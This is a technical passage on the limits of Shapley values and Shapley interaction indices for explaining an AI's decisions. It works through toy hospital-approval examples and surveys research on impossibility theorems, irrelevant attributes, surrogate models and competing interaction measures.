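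This example adapts one from Sivill and Flach to a hospital. They state that each of the two linked attributes would outrank the first, but when the inputs are evenly split, each has only half the first one's value. If the researchers drop generic drugs from their list of attributes, the Shapley value of cheapness doubles to 1/2, even though the AI and its decisions haven't changed.

Independent replacement gives generic drugs a value of zero, but it does so by scoring plans that do not exist, such as cheap plans with branded drugs. Its critics also argue that giving no credit to a cause of low cost misleads someone who wants advice on what to change. That objection is reasonable if the hospital wants to know how to get its plans approved, but a fixed baseline or independent replacement is better for finding out which attributes the AI uses.

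None of this makes much difference to a purely additive surrogate. With independent replacement, an attribute's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the gap between its value and its average. Freedman and Toni showed the AI every pair of options in both orders, so the average difference between option A and option B is zero on every attribute. On the log-odds scale, the Shapley values therefore equal the contributions they had already used to find each choice's revealed driver.

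The Shapley values change on the probability scale. In the earlier hospital example, the contributions to the log-odds were −1.2 for safety, 1.6 for effectiveness and 0.3 for affordability. The Shapley values for the probability of choosing A are −24, +35 and +6 percentage points, which together raise it from 50%, the baseline for two equally good plans, to 67%.

### Why a Shapley value can mislead about nearby cases

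An attribute can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would not increase the output, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose an AI scores plans by cost alone. With only one attribute, efficiency requires the Shapley value of cost to equal the plan's score minus the average score. A value of zero therefore means that the plan's score is average, but a slightly cheaper plan could still score higher, lower or the same.

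Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general theorem. It covers any attribution method that satisfies efficiency, which they call completeness, and a limited form of linearity. The linearity condition applies when the model is a sum of functions of one attribute each, and it requires each attribute's attribution to depend only on that attribute's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, both satisfy these conditions.

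In the theorem, a user sees only the attribution for one case. From this, the user has to decide which of two behaviours the model has when one attribute varies within a small interval around that case. For example, the output might rise or fall. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of being right about each behaviour, for whichever model makes that chance lowest. The theorem states that

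specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have a 50% chance of being right in each case, which already reaches this limit. The theorem requires three conditions:

1. The attribute varies continuously around the case. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof extends to discrete attributes with more than a few values.
2. Part of the baseline distribution lies near the interval but outside it.
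3. The class of possible models can combine either behaviour inside the interval with any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Reasonably large neural networks can do this.

The proof uses the freedom in the third condition. Whatever a model does inside the interval, adjusting its outputs elsewhere can shift the average to produce any chosen attribution. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if they behave in opposite ways near the case.

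This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is no better than guessing for every model, or for a typical one. It also does not apply when the user knows that the model is linear, so it does not cover Freedman and Toni's regression, with its three-level attributes. Boosted trees do not meet the third condition as written because they produce steps instead of sloping lines, but the same construction works with steps if the attributes take many values.

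The problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard bell curve. When n = 2, the output is rising at x = 1 whenever a is above 0.5. But if the baseline input is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the Shapley value at x = 1 is positive only when a is above 2.78, so its sign is misleading for about 31% of these curves.

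Experiments on neural networks trained on tabular and image datasets tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and methods based on the network's slope could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

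The proposed remedy is to query the model repeatedly at nearby points. Anyone who has a surrogate can do this with very little computation, so the theorem is not a serious obstacle to understanding the surrogate itself. But it is a good reason not to infer the direction of an effect from a chart of Shapley values.

### Large values for irrelevant attributes

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values on different grounds. They start from sufficient sets of attributes, whose values guarantee a decision whatever values the other attributes take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any attribute from it destroys the guarantee. An attribute is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

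One of their examples closely resembles the toy AI. In hospital terms, an AI approves a plan if it is registered and meets exactly two of the three conditions. It rejects a registered plan that meets all three. Meeting all three conditions guarantees this rejection whether or not the plan is registered, and no other minimal set of attributes guarantees it, so registration is the only irrelevant attribute. But if all 16 combinations are equally common and unknown attributes are replaced independently, registration has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each of the three conditions has a value of −0.12.

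This is because the AI never approves an unregistered plan. Learning that a plan is registered doubles its chance of approval, unless we already know that all three conditions are met. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with this problem exist for any number of attributes that is four or more.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even simpler case with two yes-or-no inputs. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. Otherwise it is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the Shapley value is zero for the first input, which guarantees the output, and 1/4 for the second, which makes no difference.

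In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) tested whether this happens outside constructed examples, using two published decision trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant attribute had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7%) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (16.8%) for the second. These cases are all the possible inputs to each tree, counted equally, so the rate among real patients or fruit could be quite different.

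### Three replies

The most natural reply is that Shapley values measure how each fact shifts the expected output, which differs from relevance as Huang and Marques-Silva define it. Consider the toy AI's approval of the effective, cheap and unsafe plan. Being effective and cheap guarantees approval, so safety is irrelevant by their definition, yet its Shapley value with random replacement is −1/6. The value is negative because someone who knew only that the plan was unsafe would expect a 25% chance of approval instead of 50%. It correctly describes the shift in expected output, but it would be wrong to conclude that making the plan safe would have changed the decision.

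Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence. They argue that an irrelevant attribute should have no importance, since nobody needs to change it to reverse the decision. They also quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who promised a contribution of zero for a feature with "no influence on the prediction". That promise is ambiguous. The null player axiom guarantees zero for an attribute that never affects the output, but registration affects other decisions. Their examples show that the axiom doesn't cover attributes that are irrelevant only in the case at hand, though many readers of a chart probably assume that it does.

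Others have questioned the definition of relevance. Logicians have proposed several notions of a minimal explanation, including those that use the fewest attributes or follow a user's preferences. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that any attribute irrelevant by their definition is also irrelevant if one counts only the smallest sufficient sets. Another difficulty is that relevance is all or nothing. A single strange combination of attributes, which might never occur, can break a guarantee and make another attribute relevant.

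A third response is to accept the criticism and change the coalition function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new functions and a simple modification to the SHAP software, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the usual choice of function. In the corrected version, a set of attributes is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not, much as a coalition of voters either wins or loses. Irrelevant attributes then always have a value of 0. In the registration example, each of the three conditions has a value of 1/3 and registration has a value of 0.

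Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of how closely two rankings agree near the top. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but the average agreement ranges from 0.00 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, which has few features to rank. The two scores clearly measure different things, but the comparison doesn't show which one a user should want.

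The corrected scores do not help with the first problem in this section, because for a plan that meets all three conditions, they are 1/3 each for both the toy AI and the additive AI. The scores are also hard to apply to a language model that answers partly at random, because no set of attributes strictly guarantees its answer.

### Values that depend on cases the AI never saw

The arguments so far apply to any model. A surrogate has a further problem, because its Shapley values can depend on its outputs for combinations of attributes that the AI was never given.

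In the earlier sample, every safe plan is cheap and every unsafe plan is expensive. The rules "approve if safe", "approve if safe and cheap" and "approve if safe or cheap" all match the toy AI perfectly there. If half the plans in the sample are safe, the Shapley values for a safe, cheap plan are as follows.

| Surrogate | Independent replacement: safe, cheap | Conditional replacement: safe, cheap |
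|---|---|---|
| Approve if safe and cheap | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Approve if safe or cheap | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Approve if safe | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

With independent replacement, safety's value varies from 1/8 to 1/2 among the three surrogates, although all have perfect fidelity on the sample. The variation comes entirely from their different predictions for plans that the AI has never judged. Conditional replacement uses only attribute combinations that occur in the sample, so it gives all three surrogates the same values. But it gives cheapness a value of 1/4 even for the surrogate that doesn't use cheapness. Neither method can make up for the plans missing from the sample.

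Freedman and Toni's randomised study left out pairs in which one drug was at least as good as the other on every attribute. Replacing all four attribute differences independently would produce such pairs about 29% of the time. This does not affect the Shapley values of their additive regression on the log-odds scale, because those values depend only on the weights and average differences, but it could affect the Shapley values of boosted trees fitted to the same choices.

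Because Shapley values are linear, the error in the surrogate's Shapley values equals the Shapley values of the difference between the AI's coalition function and the surrogate's. If the surrogate's output is within 2 percentage points of the AI's for every set of known attributes, each Shapley value is within 4 points. Ordinary held-out fidelity does not guarantee this, because the held-out cases may not resemble the inputs used in the Shapley formula.

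One solution is to fit the surrogate to those inputs. *SurrogateSHAP* measures how much different contributors' training data matter to an image generator. It samples sets of contributors, estimates the output for each set, fits boosted trees to the results and computes Shapley values from the trees. The paper also cites a method that estimates the trees' remaining errors by sampling and corrects the Shapley values for them. An auditor could do the same with an AI's decisions.

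### Computing Shapley values on the AI itself

Researchers can also skip the surrogate and test the AI directly on every combination of attributes. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 answer a Bank of England survey in the role of British households. The prompts included recent inflation figures for food, restaurants, energy and other goods, and the researchers used Shapley values to divide the model's answers among these figures. They found that GPT-3.5 was especially sensitive to food inflation, as people are.

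The main obstacle is the number of queries. With n attributes and a fixed baseline, there are 2ⁿ sets to test. That is 16 sets for four attributes, 1,024 for ten, and more than 10²⁶ for the 87 attributes in Cao and colleagues' study of language models as judges. Independent replacement takes more queries because each set needs an average over many replacements. Testing all 16 sets for one choice, with their usual 12 answers each, would have taken Freedman and Toni 192 queries. At that rate, explaining 25 choices would take 4,800 queries. They used the same number of training choices for one subject and one model setting, and the surrogate fitted to them can explain any choice.

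Speed also depends heavily on the kind of AI. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) studied models that give a decision in a single step. Testing all 512 combinations of nine features took between 13 and 54 seconds on the compact ones. Models that write out their reasoning are orders of magnitude slower. Simple additive surrogates fitted the single-step models' outputs only loosely, on both the probability and the log-odds scale, which is a good reason to test the AI directly when that is fast enough.

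Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined what happens to the Shapley axioms when an AI answers partly at random. Suppose an AI always approves a plan described as safe and cheap, approves one described only as safe half the time, and otherwise rejects. The Shapley formula uses the "only safe" answer twice, first to measure what safety adds on its own and then to measure what cheapness adds to safety. If the researchers query the AI afresh for each use, it may approve the first time and reject the second. Safety then has a value of 1 and cheapness 1/2, which violates the efficiency axiom because the values total 1.5 while the output rose by only 1.

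Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the AI's first answer to each combination and reusing it. This also cuts the number of queries from roughly n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. But the explanation depends on one random answer. If the stored answer is an approval, the values are 1 for safety and 0 for cheapness, and if it is a rejection, they are 1/2 each. The AI's true approval rate of 50% would give 3/4 and 1/4. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that storing answers can make the AI look less random than it is. Averaging several answers to each combination and reusing the average reduces the noise and preserves efficiency.

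The other axioms hold only for the observed answers. For example, an attribute has a value of zero if adding it never changes those answers, but random answers can change even when the AI ignores the attribute. Suppose an AI approves 80% of the time whatever it is told about four attributes. With one stored answer per combination, an attribute's Shapley value has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points around its true value of zero. With 12 answers per combination, it is still about 7 points.

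Another option is to remove one attribute at a time and leave the rest in place, which takes only n + 1 queries. Naudot and colleagues tried this shortcut with GPT-4.1-mini, which had to suggest a disease from a list of symptoms. The shortcut's agreement with the full Shapley values fluctuated with the number of symptoms, while the version with stored answers agreed more consistently. The shortcut fails badly on the toy AI when a plan meets all three conditions, because removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three appear to have no effect.

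Testing the AI directly removes the surrogate's errors, but the Shapley values still compress the results. For the plan that meets all three conditions, the toy AI's answers to the eight combinations reproduce its whole decision table. They show that one condition is never enough and that a third adds nothing once two are met. Nobody could learn either fact from three values of 1/3. With so few attributes, researchers can publish the answers, which are also all they need to calculate values for pairs of attributes.

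## Where Shapley interaction values go wrong

Shapley values give each attribute a single number, so they can't show whether two attributes reinforce each other or make each other redundant. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example from a language model that classifies film reviews. In "I have never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive verdict, but the pair counted strongly for it.

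Several indices therefore also assign numbers to pairs of attributes. They all average the same quantity with different weights, and these averages can hide or distort what the model does.

### From single attributes to pairs

Suppose the attributes in a set S are already known. The joint effect of attributes i and j is the change from adding both, minus the changes from adding each one separately:

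Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

As before, v is the coalition function, which gives the model's output when only some attributes are known. A positive joint effect means that the two attributes do more together than their separate effects would suggest, and a negative one means that they do less. The Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect over all sets S of the other attributes:

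I(i, j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δ(S)

These weights treat every number of other known attributes, from none to all n − 2, as equally likely.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, adapted this index for decision trees and boosted trees. Their SHAP interaction values split each pair's index into two equal halves, one for each attribute. An attribute's main effect is whatever remains of its Shapley value, φᵢ, after subtracting its halves:

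SHAP main effect of i = φᵢ − ½ Σ I(i, j)

The sum covers every other attribute j. This quantity differs from the main effect in earlier sections, which was the average difference an attribute makes to the approval rate.

In their example, a tree gives a patient a risk score of 80 for having both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20, and learning only that the patient has a fever, or only that they have a cough, raises the expected score to 40. The index for the pair is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom has a Shapley value of 30, and subtracting half the index leaves a SHAP main effect of 20. The two main effects and the two halves of the index add up to 60, the full rise from 20 to 80.

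### Joint effects that cancel

In this example, a plan meets all three conditions in the toy AI's two-of-three rule, and unknown conditions count as unmet. The joint effect of being effective and safe depends on whether the plan is already known to be cheap.

| Known to be cheap | Output with neither | With either one | With both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

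Without cheapness, effectiveness and safety are useless unless they come together, but with it, either one makes the other redundant. The Shapley interaction index gives each case a weight of one half, so the two effects cancel and the index for this pair is zero. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the SHAP main effects are 1/3 each.

The additive AI from the previous section, whose probability of approval rises by 1/3 for each condition, has the same values. So interaction values still can't distinguish the two AIs, even though one has strong interactions and the other has none.

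Lundberg and colleagues point out that the interaction index for safety and cheapness is the difference between safety's Shapley value when cheapness is always known and its value when cheapness is never known, and their algorithm uses this fact. For the toy AI, both values are 1/2, so the index is zero. But when the plan is known to be cheap, safety matters only if effectiveness is unknown, and when cheapness is unknown, safety matters only if effectiveness is known. The index compares only the averages, so it misses this reversal.

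The index can also change with the plan, even when the AI's rule stays the same. If a plan is effective and cheap but unsafe, the joint effect of effectiveness and cheapness is +1 whether or not the AI knows the plan is unsafe, because the safety condition is unmet either way, so the index for that pair is 1. If the plan is made safe, the index falls to 0.

Replacing unknown conditions with random draws gives different numbers but does not solve the problem. If all eight kinds of plan are equally common, each pair's index is −1/8 for the plan that meets all three conditions and +1/8 for a plan that meets exactly two. Each pair's index averages zero over all eight plans. A chart of average absolute values would show 1/8 for each pair, which would at least reveal that the attributes interact.

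Cancellation affects threshold rules in general. Suppose an AI approves a plan that meets at least q of n conditions, and the plan meets all of them. A pair's joint effect is +1 when exactly q − 2 of the other conditions are known, because both members of the pair are then needed. It is −1 when exactly q − 1 are known, because either member is then enough, and zero otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each possible number of other known conditions the same weight, 1/(n − 1), so the two effects cancel and the index is zero for every threshold from 2 to n − 1. For example, if an AI requires five of ten conditions, all 45 pairs have an index of zero.

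Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, noticed this for majority rules and considered it a serious defect. The Banzhaf interaction index, which Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) recommend in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, avoids some of these zeros. It gives every set of other attributes the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻², so set sizes with more possible sets count for more. For a threshold rule, the index is

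[C(n − 2, q − 2) − C(n − 2, q − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻²

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m, and is zero if r is negative or larger than m. For a two-of-four rule, this gives −1/4 for each pair, and for a three-of-four rule it gives +1/4. But it is still zero when 2q = n + 1, which is a bare majority of an odd number of conditions. The two-of-three rule is the smallest example.

Ordinary Shapley values have the same weakness. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that an attribute can influence a decision and still have a value of zero, because its contributions in different sets cancel. The paper contrasts Shapley values with global measures based on how much of the output's variance each attribute explains, in which no contribution can be negative.

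### Main effects with the wrong sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues also studied a score with a bonus for meeting every condition:

score = a + b + c + k·abc

Each of a, b and c is 1 if the plan meets that condition and 0 if it doesn't, and the plan gets a bonus of k only if it meets all three. For a plan that does, with unknown conditions treated as unmet, a pair's joint effect is 0 when the third condition is unknown and k when it is known. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values, so it is k/2 for each pair. The three pairs add up to 3k/2, even though the bonus is k.

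The SHAP main effects have to offset the excess. Each condition's main effect is its Shapley value, 1 + k/3, minus half of each of its two k/2 interactions, which leaves 1 − k/6. This is negative when k is above 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − k/3, which would be negative when k is above 3, but their own definition gives 1 − k/6. That is also the only value that makes the main effects and interactions add up to the plan's score of 3 + k.

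With a bonus of 9, the values look like this.

| | In the formula | In the SHAP interaction values |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition | 1 | −0.5 |
| Each pair | 0 | 4.5 |
| All three together | 9 | not shown |
| Total score | 12 | 12 |

Safety always adds at least one point to a plan's score, but a reader would probably conclude that it lowers the score unless something else compensates.

This can happen with simple decision rules too. If an AI approves only plans that meet all three conditions, each pair has an index of 1/2 and each condition has a SHAP main effect of −1/6. If the AI requires ten conditions instead, each pair has an index of 1/9 and each main effect is −0.4. The main effects then total −4 and the 45 pairs total 5, to explain a change in output of 1.

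The negative signs partly depend on using unmet conditions as the baseline. If the baseline is instead drawn at random from eight equally common kinds of plan, the main effects in the three-condition case are about +0.10. But a hospital could not tell from the sign under either baseline whether safety ever counts against a plan.

### Four indices for the same pair

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley–Taylor index as a replacement, in which the higher-order bonus does not affect the values for single attributes. In its second-order version, an attribute's own value is its effect when nothing else is known. Each pair gets an average of its joint effects, weighted most heavily when few other attributes are known. In the example with a bonus of 9, each condition gets 1 and each pair gets 3.

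Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, instead chooses values for single attributes and pairs whose sums best reproduce the coalition function. The sums must match the function exactly when no attributes are known and when all are known, and a weighted sum of squared errors measures the fit in between. Without the pairs, the best-fitting values are the ordinary Shapley values, so Faith-Shap naturally extends them.

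For the toy AI and a plan that meets all three conditions, Shapley–Taylor attributes the whole decision to interactions, giving 0 to each condition and 1/3 to each pair. Faith-Shap attributes none of it to interactions, giving 1/3 to each condition and 0 to each pair. We can compare the two indices by adding up the values for the conditions that are known.

| Conditions known to be met | AI's output | Faith-Shap total | Shapley–Taylor total |
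|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap fits better overall, as it is designed to do, but it is wrong by 1/3 whenever one or two conditions are known. It gives each pair a value of zero, which means that no other pair values would improve the fit, not that the conditions don't interact.

Faith-Shap does not prevent negative main effects either. With three attributes, its second-order values are the same as the SHAP interaction values, so in the bonus example it also gives 1 − k/6 to each condition and k/2 to each pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the inflation to the Shapley interaction index not satisfying efficiency, the axiom that the values should add up to the change in output. Faith-Shap satisfies efficiency and gives the same numbers here, so the lack of efficiency cannot be the whole explanation.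 Any method that reports only single attributes and pairs has to assign the three-way bonus to some of those terms.

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the indices disagree about the sign of an interaction. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes one unit, but every pair reduces the output by 0.1 units because its members may not cooperate. Two people have a joint effect of +1.9 if nobody else is working, because neither could do the task alone. Their joint effect is −1.1 if one other person is working and −0.1 if two or more are. The indices differ only in how much weight they give to each of these situations.

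| Index | Nobody else | One other | Two or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 65.5% | +0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 0.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 87.3% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | −0.11 |

Tsai and colleagues argue that the answer should be close to −0.1, the penalty they built into each pair. This makes sense if the group is usually large. But the need for a second person is also a real interaction, and it matters far more than the penalty to someone deciding whether to send one person or two. The three joint effects are more informative than any of the four averages.

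### Interactions that depend on the scale

If the AI chooses with some probability, researchers also have to decide whether to measure interactions in probabilities or in log-odds. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) defines an interaction as a departure from additivity "on the chosen response scale", so an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on the other.

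Suppose an AI's log-odds of approving a plan are −4 + 2a + 2b, where a is 1 if the plan is safe, b is 1 if it is cheap, and each is 0 otherwise. The two attributes' effects add on this scale, with no interaction. The probabilities of approval are 0.018 with neither attribute, 0.119 with either one alone and 0.500 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28. Safety and cheapness then seem to reinforce each other strongly.

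Changing only the intercept can reverse this conclusion.

| Intercept | Neither | Either one | Both | Joint effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | +28 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 |

All three AIs give safety and cheapness the same weights. The strict AI starts near 0%, where a single advantage barely changes the probability, while the lenient one is soon so close to 100% that a further advantage can add little. If a hospital compared them using probabilities, it might conclude that the strict AI treats safety and cheapness as complements and the lenient one treats them as substitutes.

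The log-odds scale isn't always the right one, though. A hospital that wants to know how many more plans the AI will approve needs probabilities, and the 28 percentage points are real. Log-odds are better for testing whether the AI adds up the attributes, because they remove the squeeze near 0% and 100%. But log-odds interactions, like regression weights, get larger when the AI chooses more consistently. If it always gives the same answer, the log-odds are infinite and researchers have to use another scale.

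A boosted-tree surrogate that adds up log-odds has interaction values on the log-odds scale. Converting its outputs to probabilities before calculating these values can therefore create interactions that the trees did not contain.

### Interactions learned from correlated attributes

A surrogate can also contain an interaction that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI gives a plan 0 points for low safety, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and ignores affordability. In the researchers' sample, each plan's affordability level matches its safety level, and the three levels are equally common.

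A decision tree fitted to these scores first separates the high-scoring plans from the rest, perhaps by safety. It can then use either attribute to separate medium from low, because both work equally well in the sample. If it happens to use affordability, the tree gives 4 points to plans with high safety, 1 point to other plans with at least medium affordability, and 0 to the rest.

This tree matches the AI perfectly in the sample. But it gives 4 points to a plan that is high on both safety and affordability, 4 to one that is high only on safety, 1 to one that is high only on affordability, and 0 to one that is low on both. The joint effect is 4 − 4 − 1 + 0 = −1. A chart of interaction values would therefore show safety and affordability as partial substitutes, even though the AI ignores affordability.

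Imperfect correlations between features can also cause problems. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) fitted a random forest to simulated data and found a moderate interaction between two correlated variables, although the rule used to simulate the data had no such interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a random forest that predicts house prices and found that most of the influential pairs of features seemed to be substitutes. They suspect this is because the features are correlated.

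The coalition function can also create interactions, even if the surrogate is perfect. Suppose an AI gives a plan one point for being safe and one for being cheap. Half of all plans are safe, half are cheap, and 90% have both properties or neither. Conditional replacement averages the score over plans that share the known attributes. The average is 1 when nothing is known. It is 1.9 when we know only that the plan is safe, because 90% of safe plans are also cheap, and it is the same when we know only that the plan is cheap. A plan that is both scores 2. The joint effect is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 1 = −0.8, although the AI just adds the points for each property.

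*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls this kind of interaction redundant, because the two attributes carry overlapping information, and distinguishes it from synergy between attributes. Independent replacement gives a joint effect of zero here, but it relies on the surrogate's outputs for unusual combinations of attribute values, where the tree in the previous example was wrong.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) proposes a test for false interactions. Researchers shuffle the outcomes among the cases, refit the model, and measure the interactions that appear. Shuffling keeps the correlations between attributes but removes any real relationship with the outcome, so an interaction in the original data counts as genuine only if it is clearly larger than those found after shuffling.

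However, shuffling also removes the AI's real response to safety, which produced the false interaction in the tree, so the test could miss errors of this kind. A stricter check is to fit an additive surrogate, use it to generate artificial choices for the same cases, and refit the trees to those choices. Any interactions in the new trees must be false, so they show how large a false interaction can get. Drawing the attributes independently avoids most of the problem.

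### Best fits and higher-order terms

Supporters of interaction indices can reply that any summary loses information, and that Faith-Shap loses as little as possible. That defence is reasonable if researchers also report how much it loses. For the toy AI's approval of a plan that meets all three conditions, the second-order Faith-Shap values account for two thirds of the variation in output across the eight sets of known conditions. A reader who saw that figure next to the zeros for pairs would know that the summary was incomplete.

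Enouen and Liu proved a general version of this limit. Faith-Shap values up to a given order are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no higher-order interactions. Otherwise, the higher-order interactions get mixed into the lower-order values. As a practical check on ordinary Shapley values, they suggest training an additive model on the same task. If it matches the black box's accuracy, the Shapley values are generally trustworthy.

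The result of this check depends on how researchers measure the match. The additive score from earlier reproduces all eight of the toy AI's decisions. But a regression that predicts the approval rate directly, as a sum of separate effects, explains only 75% of the variance. A hospital that counted only matching decisions would conclude that interactions don't matter and miss the unexplained quarter of the variance.

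The 75% comes from functional ANOVA, a method that splits a model's output into an average, a separate function for each attribute, another for each pair, and so on. When the attributes are independent, the variances of these pieces add up to the total variance. The earlier formula for the toy AI, with each condition coded as 1 or −1, already has this form:

approval = 1/2 + (x + y + z)/4 − xyz/4

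If all eight kinds of plan are equally common, single conditions account for 75% of the variance, pairs for none and the three-way term for 25%. The same breakdown also explains the Shapley values with random replacement, because each attribute receives an equal share of every term it belongs to. For the effective, cheap and unsafe plan, the three-way term is +1/4, which adds 1/12 to each attribute. Effectiveness therefore gets 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 and the lack of safety gets −1/4 + 1/12 = −1/6, as in the earlier calculation.

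These shares depend on the plans the AI sees as well as on its rule. If 90% of plans are effective, 90% are cheap and 50% are safe, all independently, then single conditions account for 59% of the variance, pairs for 32% (up from zero) and the three-way term for 9%, even though the rule has not changed.

Another solution is to keep all the higher-order terms. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which extend SHAP interaction values to larger groups of attributes. When groups of every size are included, these values reproduce the coalition function exactly. For the toy AI and a plan that meets all three conditions, each condition has a value of 0, each pair has a value of 1 and the three-way term is −2. The three pairs add up to 3, but approval counts as only 1, so the three-way term must subtract 2.

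This explanation is complete, but it uses as many numbers as there are outputs to explain. Besides the starting value, three conditions need seven terms and ten need 1,023. A table of the AI's answers to each combination contains the same information and is easier to read, at least when there are few conditions.

### Evidence from larger models

With hundreds of attributes, researchers can't list every combination, so they need a way to find the few interactions that matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random parts of one input, such as words in a review or patches in an image, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits boosted trees to the results and extracts the largest interactions from the trees. The paper tests this method on a sentiment classifier, two small Llama models that answer questions about a text, and CLIP, which matches images with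 captions.

On average across the datasets, ProxySPEX reconstructed the models' outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than the lasso, a purely additive surrogate. ProxySPEX kept improving with more queries after the lasso had stopped. Butler and colleagues also used each method to choose which parts of the input to remove. Removing the parts ProxySPEX chose changed the output by over 20% more than removing those the lasso chose.

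This is good evidence that the models combine parts of their input in ways that an additive surrogate can't represent. But the evidence comes from inputs with randomly hidden parts, typically about half the words, and the models may combine words differently in ordinary text. A better reconstruction also doesn't show that the value for any particular pair is correct, because claims about interactions need much higher fidelity than claims about single attributes.

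ProxySPEX is efficient because interactions in these models tend to be hierarchical, meaning that when several attributes interact strongly, smaller groups of them usually do too. Butler and colleagues found that over 80% of the relevant smaller groups were also among the strongest terms. The toy AI is an exception, since it has a three-way term but no pairwise terms in the 1 and −1 coding. A threshold rule inside a larger model could be harder to find for the same reason.

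*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more accurate method called ProxySHAP. It also fits boosted trees, but calculates the trees' interaction indices exactly and can then correct them. Because the indices are linear, the AI's index equals the trees' index plus the index of the difference between the AI and the trees. To make the correction, ProxySHAP estimates this second index from the queries it has already made.

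Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP's estimates had lower errors than ProxySPEX's and a leading regression method's, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helped most for pairs when there were fewer than 30 attributes. For larger groups it could make the estimates worse, because its random error grows quickly with group size. Many of the models being explained were boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based surrogate, but ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks.

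Most of these tests measured how closely ProxySHAP's estimates matched the true indices, not whether the indices are good explanations. Even a perfect estimate of the Shapley interaction index would be zero for the toy AI's approval of a plan that meets all three conditions. ProxySHAP can calculate ten indices, which makes it easier to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of index.

### When to use a four-cell comparison

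The indices are easier to choose between once the question is specific.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How much does knowing one attribute change another's Shapley value? | Shapley interaction index |
| What does each attribute do on its own, and how much is left for pairs to explain? | Shapley–Taylor |
| Which values for attributes and pairs best reproduce the outputs? | Faith-Shap |
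| What is a pair's joint effect if every set of other attributes counts equally? | Banzhaf interaction index |
| How much of the variation among these cases comes from interactions? | Functional ANOVA |

None of these measures directly shows how one attribute's effect changes when another is present, which is often what people want to know. To show this, researchers can hold everything else fixed and report the model's output in four cases: with neither attribute, with each one alone, and with both.

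The four outputs also show the kind of interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative index can mean either that two attributes substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. For example, safety and low cost substitute for each other if an AI approves plans that are safe or cheap. If another AI approves effective plans unless they carry a warning, the warning switches off the influence of effectiveness.

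| | Neither | First attribute only | Second attribute only | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
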